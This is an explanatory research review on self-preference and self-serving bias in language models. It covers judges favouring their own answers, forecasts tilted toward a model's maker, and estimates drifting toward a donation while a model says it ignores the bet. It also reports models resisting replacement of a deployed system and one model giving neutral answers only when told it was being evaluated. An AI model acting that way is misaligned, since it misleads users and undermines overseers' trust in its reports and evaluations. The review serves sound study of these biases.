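Their choices do not rule out self-interest in the models, because strong caution could have outweighed it. GPT-4o may have been protecting itself or only pursuing its assigned goal, since the same option served both. To isolate self-interest, the experimenter would need to keep the goal and the damage the same and change only whether success saves the model or some other system from termination.

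## Model judges and their own answers

Researchers now use language models to grade answers on a large scale because human grading is slow and expensive. The judge usually reads a question and two unlabelled answers, then votes for the one it considers better. One of those answers may be its own. A vote for that answer could show favouritism, but a judge that misunderstood the question could cast the same vote. In an early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to vote for their own news summaries. Later researchers found similar habits in other tasks and interpreted them as self-preference, or even narcissism.

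### Better answers and confused judges

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, factual and programming questions so they could check which answer was right. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

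*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three other models as the standard for open-ended tasks. Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers better than Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama put the figure at 50.0%. The panel put it at 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, although comparing its figure with Llama's alone would suggest mild favouritism.

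Knowing which answer is better does not settle the matter, because a confused judge can also overrate itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break a judge's overrating of itself into two parts:

$$\text{overrating} = (1-a)\,v_{\text{lose}} - a\,(1-v_{\text{win}}).$$

Here *a* is the share of contests that the model's answers deserve to win. The other two terms are the model's average vote for its own answer when that answer deserves to lose and when it deserves to win. Each vote is a probability.

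Suppose a weak model deserves to win 8% of its contests but judges them by tossing a coin. It picks itself 50% of the time, so it overrates itself by 42 percentage points. It has no preference for itself, and would overrate any equally weak model by the same amount. The smallest model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, overrated itself by 41.7 points.

### An equally wrong answer from another model

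Looking only at a judge model's wrong answers selects the questions it finds hardest. If the judge could not solve a problem, it may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore compare the judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

Suppose judge *J* gave answer *o<sub>J</sub>* to question *x* and lost to a reference answer *o<sub>R</sub>*. The researchers find another model *K* whose answer *o<sub>K</sub>* also lost to that reference. They show the judge each losing answer alongside the reference, in both orders, and calculate

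$$\Delta(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where *s<sub>J</sub>* is the probability that the judge votes for the losing answer. If several other models also lost, the second term is the average over them. The test statistic divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)/N}}.$$

A judge that is merely confused should give both losing answers about the same vote, so the mean difference between its votes should be close to zero. The difference should be positive if the judge favours its own answers.

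The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including the three described above. The table shows six of their 54 combinations of judge and test.

| Judge and test | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for others' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY (reading) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval (general requests) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
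| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU (factual knowledge) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Without the control, all of Llama-3.1-8B's 33.5% vote for its own wrong answers on QuALITY would count as self-preference. But it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often, so it showed no self-preference. The paper lists the result as a fall from 33.5% to −7.6%, but the second number is the difference between those two voting rates. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, voted for its own wrong answers more than twice as often as for other models', so 22.9 of its original 43.5 points remained after the control.

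Qwen2.5-0.5B judged almost exactly as if it were tossing a coin. It chose the losing answer close to 50% of the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's, so its apparent preference for its own answers came from an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

### What the 89.6% measures

The paper's descriptions of its main result seem to conflict. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which reads as if most of the self-preference survived. But the introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion puts the remainder at 10.4%.

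For each combination of judge and dataset, the paper calculates the percentage reduction in self-preference, which equals the vote for others' losing answers divided by the vote for the judge's own. The reduction is 47.4% for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval and 122.7% for Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY. The average is 89.6% over the 50 combinations that do not involve news summaries, and 93.5% over all 54.

The remaining 10.4% is an average, not the share of judges that favour themselves. Reductions above 100%, from judges that favoured other models' answers, partly offset the results of judges that favoured their own. Capping each reduction at 100% would lower the average reduction to 85.4%. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers, though some are as small as one point. In 21 combinations, the difference is zero or negative.

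### The preferences that remain

Much of the remaining self-preference is in larger models. On MMLU, it rose from 2.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 19.3 in the 72-billion version. On the maths problems, only the two largest Qwen models showed a significant preference, and those results are based on 24 and 20 problems. On translation and truthfulness, all three judges tested favoured their own answers, by 3.1 to 12.3 points. Reasoning before voting did not reliably reduce self-preference. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the preference on MMLU from 10.3 points to −4.8, but raised it on the maths problems from 9.4 to 18.9.

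Confirmation bias could explain some of what remains. If a model believes the answer to a multiple-choice question is C, it will write C and later vote for C. Another model's wrong answer may be B, which the judge can reject without bias against its author. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only models that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. On average across maths, factual and programming questions, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. Agreement with the final answer therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

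A strong model's mistakes may also be more convincing than a weak model's. When the researchers used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, the preference shrank to 2.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, both within the margin of error, but stayed at 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. These checks are rough because some of their baseline figures do not match the main results. Gemma-2-27B, for example, averages −6.8 points in the checks but has a positive difference on all three kinds of question in the main results.

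Matching answers by outcome can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers, because two answers can lose to the same reference by very different margins. On news summaries, GPT-4 was compared with three newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 could have favoured its own and still voted for theirs more often. The main test also covers only answers that deserved to lose, so it would fail to detect a judge that overrates its own answers when two answers are equally good.

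### A shared taste for model-written text

When an experiment compares a model's text with a person's, a general preference for model-written text can look like self-preference. Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films, had five models write their own, and then had the same models choose between the human and model versions. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. An experiment that tested only GPT-4 on its own descriptions would have seemed to show strong self-preference.

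Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these choices to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The analysis describes the share of choices won by writer *i* with judge *j* as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

The term *a<sub>i</sub>* measures how much all the judges favor that writer, and *b<sub>j</sub>* measures how much that judge favors model-written text in general. The premium γ applies only when the writer and the judge are the same model. With five writers and five judges, γ equals the average of the five self-judged shares minus the average of the other twenty.

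For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. Across all three, it was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the analysis detected no premium. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Treating every choice as independent would have made the overall premium look highly significant, but the results for a given writer and judge could change considerably between runs. In one case, GPT-4's film summaries won anywhere from 54% to 70% of choices with GPT-3.5 as the judge, depending on the run.

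Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but the underlying counts are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Tan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which models answered questions using one passage retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Analysed in the same way, their results show a much larger premium, 14.8 points. Žatuchin points out that a model's own passage restates what the model already believes. A model's preference for its own writing therefore looks the same as a preference for text that agrees with it.

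### Evidence from newer judges

The best evidence that current models favour their own answers comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. To hold quality constant, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

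All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. These figures are a poor guide to which model is most biased, because the largest possible gap depends on how highly the other judges rank a model's answers. They ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its gap of 0.97 was almost as large as it could be.

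Confusion could explain some of the smaller gaps, since a weak judge that guesses will rank its own poor answers too high. It cannot easily explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Sol's answers at about 4.7 out of eight, close to where random guessing would put them, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7.

The results may still reflect a standard that a model applies to all answers. If Sol's standard for a good answer includes listing drug doses, it will list them in its own answers and favor any answer that does the same. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the average gap, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, so the preference does not depend on seeing the model's name. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to disagree with the panel.

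Other findings also point to shared standards or style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's overrating of itself fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never scored their own answers, but they still favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points according to Žatuchin's summary. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found judges modestly lenient towards their own family after controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

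Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on requirements that a program can check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. On programming tests, this ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of 12 judges and reached 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratio was significantly above 1 for only two judges.

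However, the ratio of 20 compares failures on different sets of tests. GPT-5 presumably fails mostly on hard tests, while weaker models also fail on easy ones, where mistakes are easier to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty, but the equally-wrong-answer control would show how much of GPT-5's ratio remains.

Model judges do not generally favour their own answers over equally good ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about equally. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4% from pairs written by other models. For Claude Sonnet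 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%. The baseline does not show whether other judges would also have liked LongCat's answers or disliked Claude's.

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test material. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for all three to translate, then scored the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When a separate program scored the translations, each model still had an average advantage on its own texts, though a smaller one. Some of the apparent bias therefore came from the test material rather than the judging.

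### The words "your own"

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and each other's selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. This preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating.

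A preference reappeared when the researchers added labels. They described the same selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Ratings averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and the true author made no significant difference. Neither quality nor confusion about the task can explain this, because the selections were identical and confusion should affect both labels equally.

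Distrust of an unnamed model might explain part of the gap, but it less easily explains why eight of the ten judges also rated selections labelled as their own higher than the same selections without a label. This result resembles the earlier finding that a model's bias toward its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, however, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. The effect also differs from the one in the medical experiment, where real model names slightly reduced self-preference. A judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, or the name may have a reputation that affects the ratings, whereas "your own" explicitly attributes the work to the judge.

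## Forecasts that change with the company named

A judge can rate the same work higher when it is described as "your own". Naming a model's maker can have a similar effect on the model's forecast, as in the earlier example about the AI bubble. Betley and colleagues measured this effect in six models, using two questions in which only the company's name changed. The effect is hard to explain by confirmation bias, negativity bias or caution about harm.

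### One question, six companies

In the question about the AI bubble, the user is considering investing in a company they hope will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The investment makes sense only if the bubble doesn't pop soon, so the user asks how likely it is to pop within five years. The user names Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI, and a lower probability is better news for whichever company is named.

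In the question about AGI, the user shares a post in which Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, argues that they will not lead to AGI. The post ends by tagging one of the same six companies. The user asks how likely language models are to lead to AGI within about a decade, whichever company builds it. Here a higher probability is the favourable answer.

Betley and colleagues wrote three wordings of each question and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of model, wording and company. The table shows how many percentage points more favourable each model's average answer was to its own maker than to the other five companies. The brackets give the range across the three wordings.

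| Model | AI bubble | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.2 (1.1 to 4.9) | +2.8 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.5 (5.0 to 8.1) | +3.2 (1.4 to 6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.3 (0.1 to 3.7) | +0.8 (−0.3 to 2.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.7) | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 (−0.6 to 0.7) | −0.3 (−1.0 to 0.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.2 (−1.7 to −0.5) | −3.9 (−9.7 to 0.4) |

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic in every wording of both questions. The GPT models favoured OpenAI in some wordings and disfavoured it in others, so their averages are close to zero. Gemini slightly disfavoured Google, though most of its gap on the AGI question came from a single wording.

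These effects are small. When the user named another company, Opus 4.8 typically answered 50% for the bubble and 25% for AGI. Its shifts of 3.2 and 2.8 points from those answers each change the odds by a factor of about 1.15, compared with the 1.67 that a single ball from Barron's urns should produce.

A question's wording sometimes affects the forecast about as much as the company named in it. On the bubble question, GPT-5.5 leaned a point against OpenAI in one wording and 0.7 points towards it in another, and both gaps were statistically significant because there were so many answers. A test with only one wording could have found a bias in either direction, so a gap of a point or less is weak evidence of bias.

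Betley and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a ranking. They tested most of their tasks on Claude first, and chose them partly because Claude showed an effect. A result near zero is also ambiguous, because GPT-5.5 might have no preference for OpenAI, or might have one that does not show in its forecasts.

*Corporate Loyalty* gives a reason not to conclude that GPT models are neutral about OpenAI. Its pre-registered experiment had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The experiment found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. A model might well soften its discussion of a scandal without changing a numerical forecast, so the two results for OpenAI are compatible.

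### What the swap rules out

A model has the same prior about the bubble whether the user mentions Anthropic or Meta, so confirmation bias about the bubble should distort both answers equally. Negativity bias and caution about a crash should too, since the bad news and the danger are the same in both prompts. Sycophancy towards a hopeful investor is also unlikely to explain a difference between the answers, because the user has the same hopes for every company.

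Claude gave lower numbers for Anthropic on the bubble question but higher numbers on the AGI question, so a habit of giving low numbers whenever its maker is named cannot explain both results.

However, neither question measures how heavily the model weighs evidence, because the model gives one number and receives no new evidence. The name of the user's investment is irrelevant to the bubble, so the correct shift is zero, and the weight, which is the observed shift divided by the correct one, is undefined. The experiment shows that a judgement depends on the maker's name, but not that the model discounts evidence against its maker.

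A task about career advice comes closer. The user has an interesting job at one company and an offer of a better-paid but duller job as a team leader at another. They ask only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. Betley and colleagues used every ordered pair of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the two companies, and had another model score each summary from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving).

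Claude models' summaries supported leaving a job more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. One paper that Claude Fable 5 often cited argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also changed, with an average score of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second.

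The change in how often Fable 5 cited the paper is a bias in the model's choice of evidence to present. The change in the summaries is closer to self-serving updating, because the model drew different lessons from the same study. But the summaries were written for the user and do not show how far the study would have moved the model's own estimate.

### What a model may believe about each company

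A model may have learned different things about each company, so naming one could lead it to answer a slightly different question. When someone who might invest in Google asks about the AI bubble, the model may consider how Google in particular would fare. In a reply to readers, Betley and colleagues say that this accounts for all of Gemini's lean against Google on the bubble question, but not for Claude's lean towards Anthropic. The AGI question is less likely to be misread this way because it asks about any company.

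Even there, the tag could lead a model to draw on relevant facts. In one example of Opus 4.8's reasoning on the AGI question, it cites a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI-like abilities could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the tag prompts a model to consider an optimistic forecast, its own forecast may rise without any loyalty to Anthropic. If this is the cause, GPT and Gemini should also become more optimistic when the post tags Anthropic.

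If every model gave a lower chance of a crash when the user named Anthropic, only Claude would seem loyal, even though all the models made the same adjustment. To rule this out, researchers need to subtract the change that other makers' models show for the same name from the change that Claude shows.

A grading task shows why that subtraction is needed. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents files of answers all written by one model, with each answer randomly labelled as the work of Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 chose the proofs labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. But an agent running on a Qwen model, which had no tie to Anthropic or OpenAI, also favoured the Anthropic labels. Some of Claude's preference may therefore reflect a reputation that also influences other models.

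Reputation cannot easily explain the results for everyday requests. The researchers separately asked Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate how capable each labelled model was. For these requests, each rated the other company's larger model higher, yet more often picked answers carrying its own company's label. For proofs, Opus 4.7's ratings agreed with its choices, so a belief about ability could explain that result.

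### Changing the identity instead of the company

A study can also hold learned beliefs constant by keeping the model and the companies the same and changing which model it identifies as. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* used this method in a word-association task. A model received a list of good words, such as "love", and bad words, such as "war", and had to write one of two names after each. A score of 100% means it always paired its own name with the good words and the rival's with the bad ones, and 50% means no preference.

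On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 98% against Gemini. It scored 53% through OpenAI's API, which gave it no information about its identity. Adding a line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the score to 94%, and adding one that identified it as Gemini lowered the score to 0.2%.

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was Gemini. When told it was "Kingo", an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI, it favoured that company, which it could not have learned about in training.

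The effect also appeared in practical judgements, but it was much smaller. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| GPT-4o told it is | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o had the same learned information about both products in every condition, so that information cannot explain why its preference reversed. Learned information still mattered in other cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a chatbot built on Claude as safer than one built on Gemini even when told it was Gemini, but the gap was larger when it was told it was Claude.

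A model told that it is Gemini might just be role-playing. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. They conclude that role-playing doesn't explain it, but the test is weak because a model could be role-playing and also fail to follow the instruction. Better evidence against role-playing is that models also paired good words with "me" when the prompt gave them no identity.

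The identity experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models that are now old, and pairing words is very different from weighing evidence. The method would be easy to apply to the bubble question, provided Claude accepted the false identity. If Claude still favoured Anthropic after a prompt told it that it was GPT, the likelier cause would be a learned belief about Anthropic, but the assigned identity would be the cause if it switched to OpenAI.

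### Estimates that send money to a good cause

A model can also skew an estimate to favor something other than itself or its maker. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate nine quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and used each model's median answer as a threshold. They then asked again, adding that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold, or to a bad cause if it was not. Half of the prompts reversed this rule, so a general tendency to guess high or low would cancel out.

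An unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. The bias score rescales the share of estimates on that side, *p*, so that no effect scores 0 and a complete one scores 1:

$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p - 0.5).$$

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates on the good side.

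The models' reasoning shows how the estimates drifted. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million spots. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, where it stopped. It had said several times that it was ignoring the bet. Opus 4.8's final answer stayed on the good side 92% of the time when its first estimate was there, and crossed over from the bad side 48% of the time. Most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side.

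An accountant who rechecks the sums only when the total is disappointing will end up with flattering accounts, even if each check is honest. A model could likewise distort a conclusion by rechecking only unwelcome results, while weighing each piece of evidence correctly. An experiment that measures evidence weights one item at a time would not detect this.

Other people, rather than the model, stand to win or lose these bets. One of the strongest effects came from a version in which the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate fell on the wrong side. In another version, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models' estimates tended to favour the user, so sycophancy may contribute to their scores.

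Because the answer triggers the donation, a model might deliberately state an estimate other than its best one, just as a cautious triage model may act on a risk it rates as small. Qwen3.6 often wrote that it was aiming for the good side. Opus 4.7's bias fell almost to zero when the prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation, so the model could give nearly neutral estimates.

The donation task also makes the results about companies harder to interpret. A model that considers Anthropic's success good for the world could bias its forecasts for moral reasons, without considering its own interests. Betley and colleagues point out that Anthropic discusses its mission at length in Claude's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, although it also instructs Claude there not to privilege the company's interests when helping users. Researchers could test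 this explanation by naming an organisation that Claude has no tie to but considers equally good for the world.

Asking a model whether it was biased is unlikely to settle the matter. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the nine estimation questions and found that models were less likely to acknowledge a bias in their past answers than to predict one in their future answers.

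### Predictions about "you" and about AI agents in general

Changing the subject of a question can also show how models judge their own conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" and compared both predictions with the models' measured behaviour. The study covered nine models and nine sets of tests, with three of the models tested both with and without reasoning.

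On the six sets that measured harmful behaviour, predictions about "you" were 15 percentage points lower on average than predictions about AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models were given the exact test questions. A preference for low numbers cannot explain this, because models gave themselves the higher figure when the question was how often the model would answer correctly.

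The gap alone does not show which prediction was wrong. The table gives the average error for five of the nine sets when models had only a description of the situation. A negative error means the prediction was too low.

| Behaviour | Error for "you" | Error for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | −8 points | +5 points |
| Gaming a test for points | −2 points | +31 points |
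| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 points | −35 points |
| Harmful acts in staged scenarios | −33 points | −17 points |
| Answering correctly | −8 points | −15 points |

For gaming tests, the predictions about "you" were nearly right on average, and the gap arose because the predictions about AI agents in general were too harsh. For the staged scenarios, both sets of predictions were too low, but those about "you" were further off. An experimenter who knew only the gap between the two sets would call both results self-flattery. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory.

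These predictions are priors, so they do not show how the models update. In a separate experiment that supplied evidence, six of the models read records of their own and one another's past behaviour, labelled by name, and predicted the rest. They predicted their own behaviour no better than that of the others. However, the score measured whether they ranked situations correctly, so a model could have understated all its own faults by the same amount without lowering its score.

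The gap may not be specific to a model's forecasts about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the six models about misusing tools under pressure, the models denied that they would do it and gave the same denial about every other model the researchers named. Their answers varied with the situation only when the questions were about AI agents in general. If the models' answers about themselves had been compared only with those general answers, this difference between named models and an unnamed group would have looked like self-flattery, a mistake that can be avoided by also asking about a named rival.

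## How to separate the errors in one experiment

Most experiments on bias in models change one feature of a task and check whether the apparent bias shrinks, reverses or persists. The table sorts the main results by the feature that changed.

| What changed | Source | What happened to the apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence agreed with the model's current answer | Sadhu and colleagues | A large gap appeared in puzzles about invented objects |
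| Whether a patient got worse or better | Zeng and Zhang | The stronger response to strong bad news persisted after the headroom correction |
| Whether the model had chosen the slot machine | Schubert and colleagues | The preference for good outcomes reversed for the unchosen machine |
| A rating scale or two categories | Lu and colleagues | Two categories made judgements more negative, even without the word "no" |
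| Who had given the first answer | Kumaran and colleagues | The attachment to it disappeared when the prompt credited another model |
| Who had written a wrong answer | Roytburg and colleagues | Most of the average self-preference disappeared, but many judges kept some |
| Which company the user named | Betley and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic, while GPT models were near zero |
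| Which of two systems the model played | Migliarini and colleagues | Many models reversed their decision to suit their role |
| The stated cost of a missed emergency | Yamin and colleagues | Caution followed the stated cost closely in some models and weakly in others |

The models had nothing to gain from the puzzles, patients, slot machines or headlines, yet their responses were still lopsided. The experiments with company names and assigned roles are better evidence of favouritism because they changed little except the stake, but neither experiment measured how much weight the models gave to evidence. To find a self-serving asymmetry, an experimenter has to vary both the stake and the other features in the same experiment, measure how the models update, and subtract the effects of the other features.

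### Crossing five features

Suppose an inspector who is right three times in four reports on AI systems, so every report has a strength of 3 to 1. The judging model reads some background about a system and gives the probability of a flattering claim, such as that the system translates better than most. In a separate conversation, it reads the same background plus the inspector's report and gives the probability again. The experimenter varies five features:

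| Feature | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The judging model | A rival |
| News | Good: supports the flattering claim | Bad: contradicts it |
| Prior | 80% | 20% |
| Content | Harmless | Alarming |
| Question | "How likely is the claim to be true?" | "How likely is it to be false?" |

A crossed design uses all 32 combinations of these settings. The experimenter reverses answers to the second question by subtracting them from 100%, then calculates an evidence weight for each combination.

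Most alarming news is also bad news, such as a report that a system leaks customers' data. To separate the effect of alarming content from that of bad news, the experiment also needs alarming reports that count as successes, such as the earlier example of skill at breaking into computers. The harmless reports can describe good and bad translations. A model may not classify skill at hacking as good news, so the experimenter should ask it separately how it would classify each report.

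Each error then has its own comparison:

| Error | Compare the average evidence weight of |
|---|---|
| Self-serving asymmetry | Good news about the model and bad news about the rival, against the reverse |
| Negativity bias | All bad news against all good news |
| Confirmation bias | News that agrees with the prior against news that contradicts it |
| Exaggerated danger | Alarming reports against harmless ones |
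| Preference for high or low numbers | News that calls for a higher number against news that calls for a lower one |

Each comparison is between 16 combinations and the other 16. If the errors simply add up, each one contributes equally to both sides of every comparison except its own, so it cancels out there.

This works only if both subjects appear with both priors. If the model always started at 80% for itself and 20% for the rival, the comparisons for self-serving updating and confirmation bias would be identical.

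Caution about harm can make a model exaggerate danger, and it can also make the model act at a lower probability of danger. To test for the second effect, the experimenter can ask for a recommendation in a separate conversation and state how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Some of the alarming evidence should count against keeping the model as it is. Migliarini and colleagues report that role-based reversals persisted even when keeping the deployed system was an explicit security risk. Caution about security should have favoured replacing the system, so it is a poor explanation for the refusals to replace it.

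If the weights of individual updates have a standard deviation of 1, the experiment needs about 800 updates, or 25 per combination, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2. The 25 updates in each combination should use different background stories, because repeating one story shows only how the model responds to that story.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives evidence a base weight of 1. Negativity bias adds 0.2 to the weight of bad news and subtracts 0.2 from the weight of good news. The judge also favours itself, which adds 0.1 for news in its favour and subtracts 0.1 for news against it. Bad news about the rival counts as news in the judge's favour.

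| Subject | Good news | Bad news | Favourable minus unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | −0.2 |
| The rival | 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 | +0.6 |

An experimenter who tested only news about the model would find a gap of −0.2 and call the judge self-critical. One who tested only news about the rival would find +0.6, three times the true self-serving gap. The average of the two gives the right answer:

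$$\text{self-serving gap} = \frac{-0.2+0.6}{2} = 0.2.$$

Half the difference between them gives the negativity gap:

$$\text{negativity gap} = \frac{0.6-(-0.2)}{2} = 0.4.$$

These match the assumptions, because favourable and unfavourable news differ by 0.1 − (−0.1) and bad and good news by 0.2 − (−0.2).

Such errors are easy to miss when measured in percentage points. From a prior of 50%, good news with a strength of 3 to 1 should raise the probability to 75%. This judge raises it to 72.9% for itself and 68.3% for the rival.

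The judge may also have confirmation bias, which in this example adds 0.15 for news that agrees with the prior and subtracts 0.15 for news that contradicts it. If the judge starts at 80% for itself and 20% for the rival, the two differences become +0.1 and +0.9. Their average is 0.5, so the self-serving gap looks more than twice its true size of 0.2. Testing the opposite priors as well gives differences of −0.5 and +0.3, which average −0.1. The average of all four differences is again 0.2.

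### Adding a subject with no stake

The self-serving gap does not show whether a judge is generous to itself or hard on its rival. Suppose another judge has the same negativity bias and makes no further adjustment for news about itself, but adds 0.2 for bad news about the rival and subtracts 0.2 for good news about the rival. The differences are then −0.4 for itself and +0.8 for the rival. The self-serving gap is again 0.2, but the apparent negativity gap rises to 0.6.

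A neutral control separates the two cases. When reports are about a system the judge has no tie to, both judges give bad news 0.4 more weight than good news. The second judge does the same with news about itself, so all of its favouritism comes from how it weighs news about the rival.

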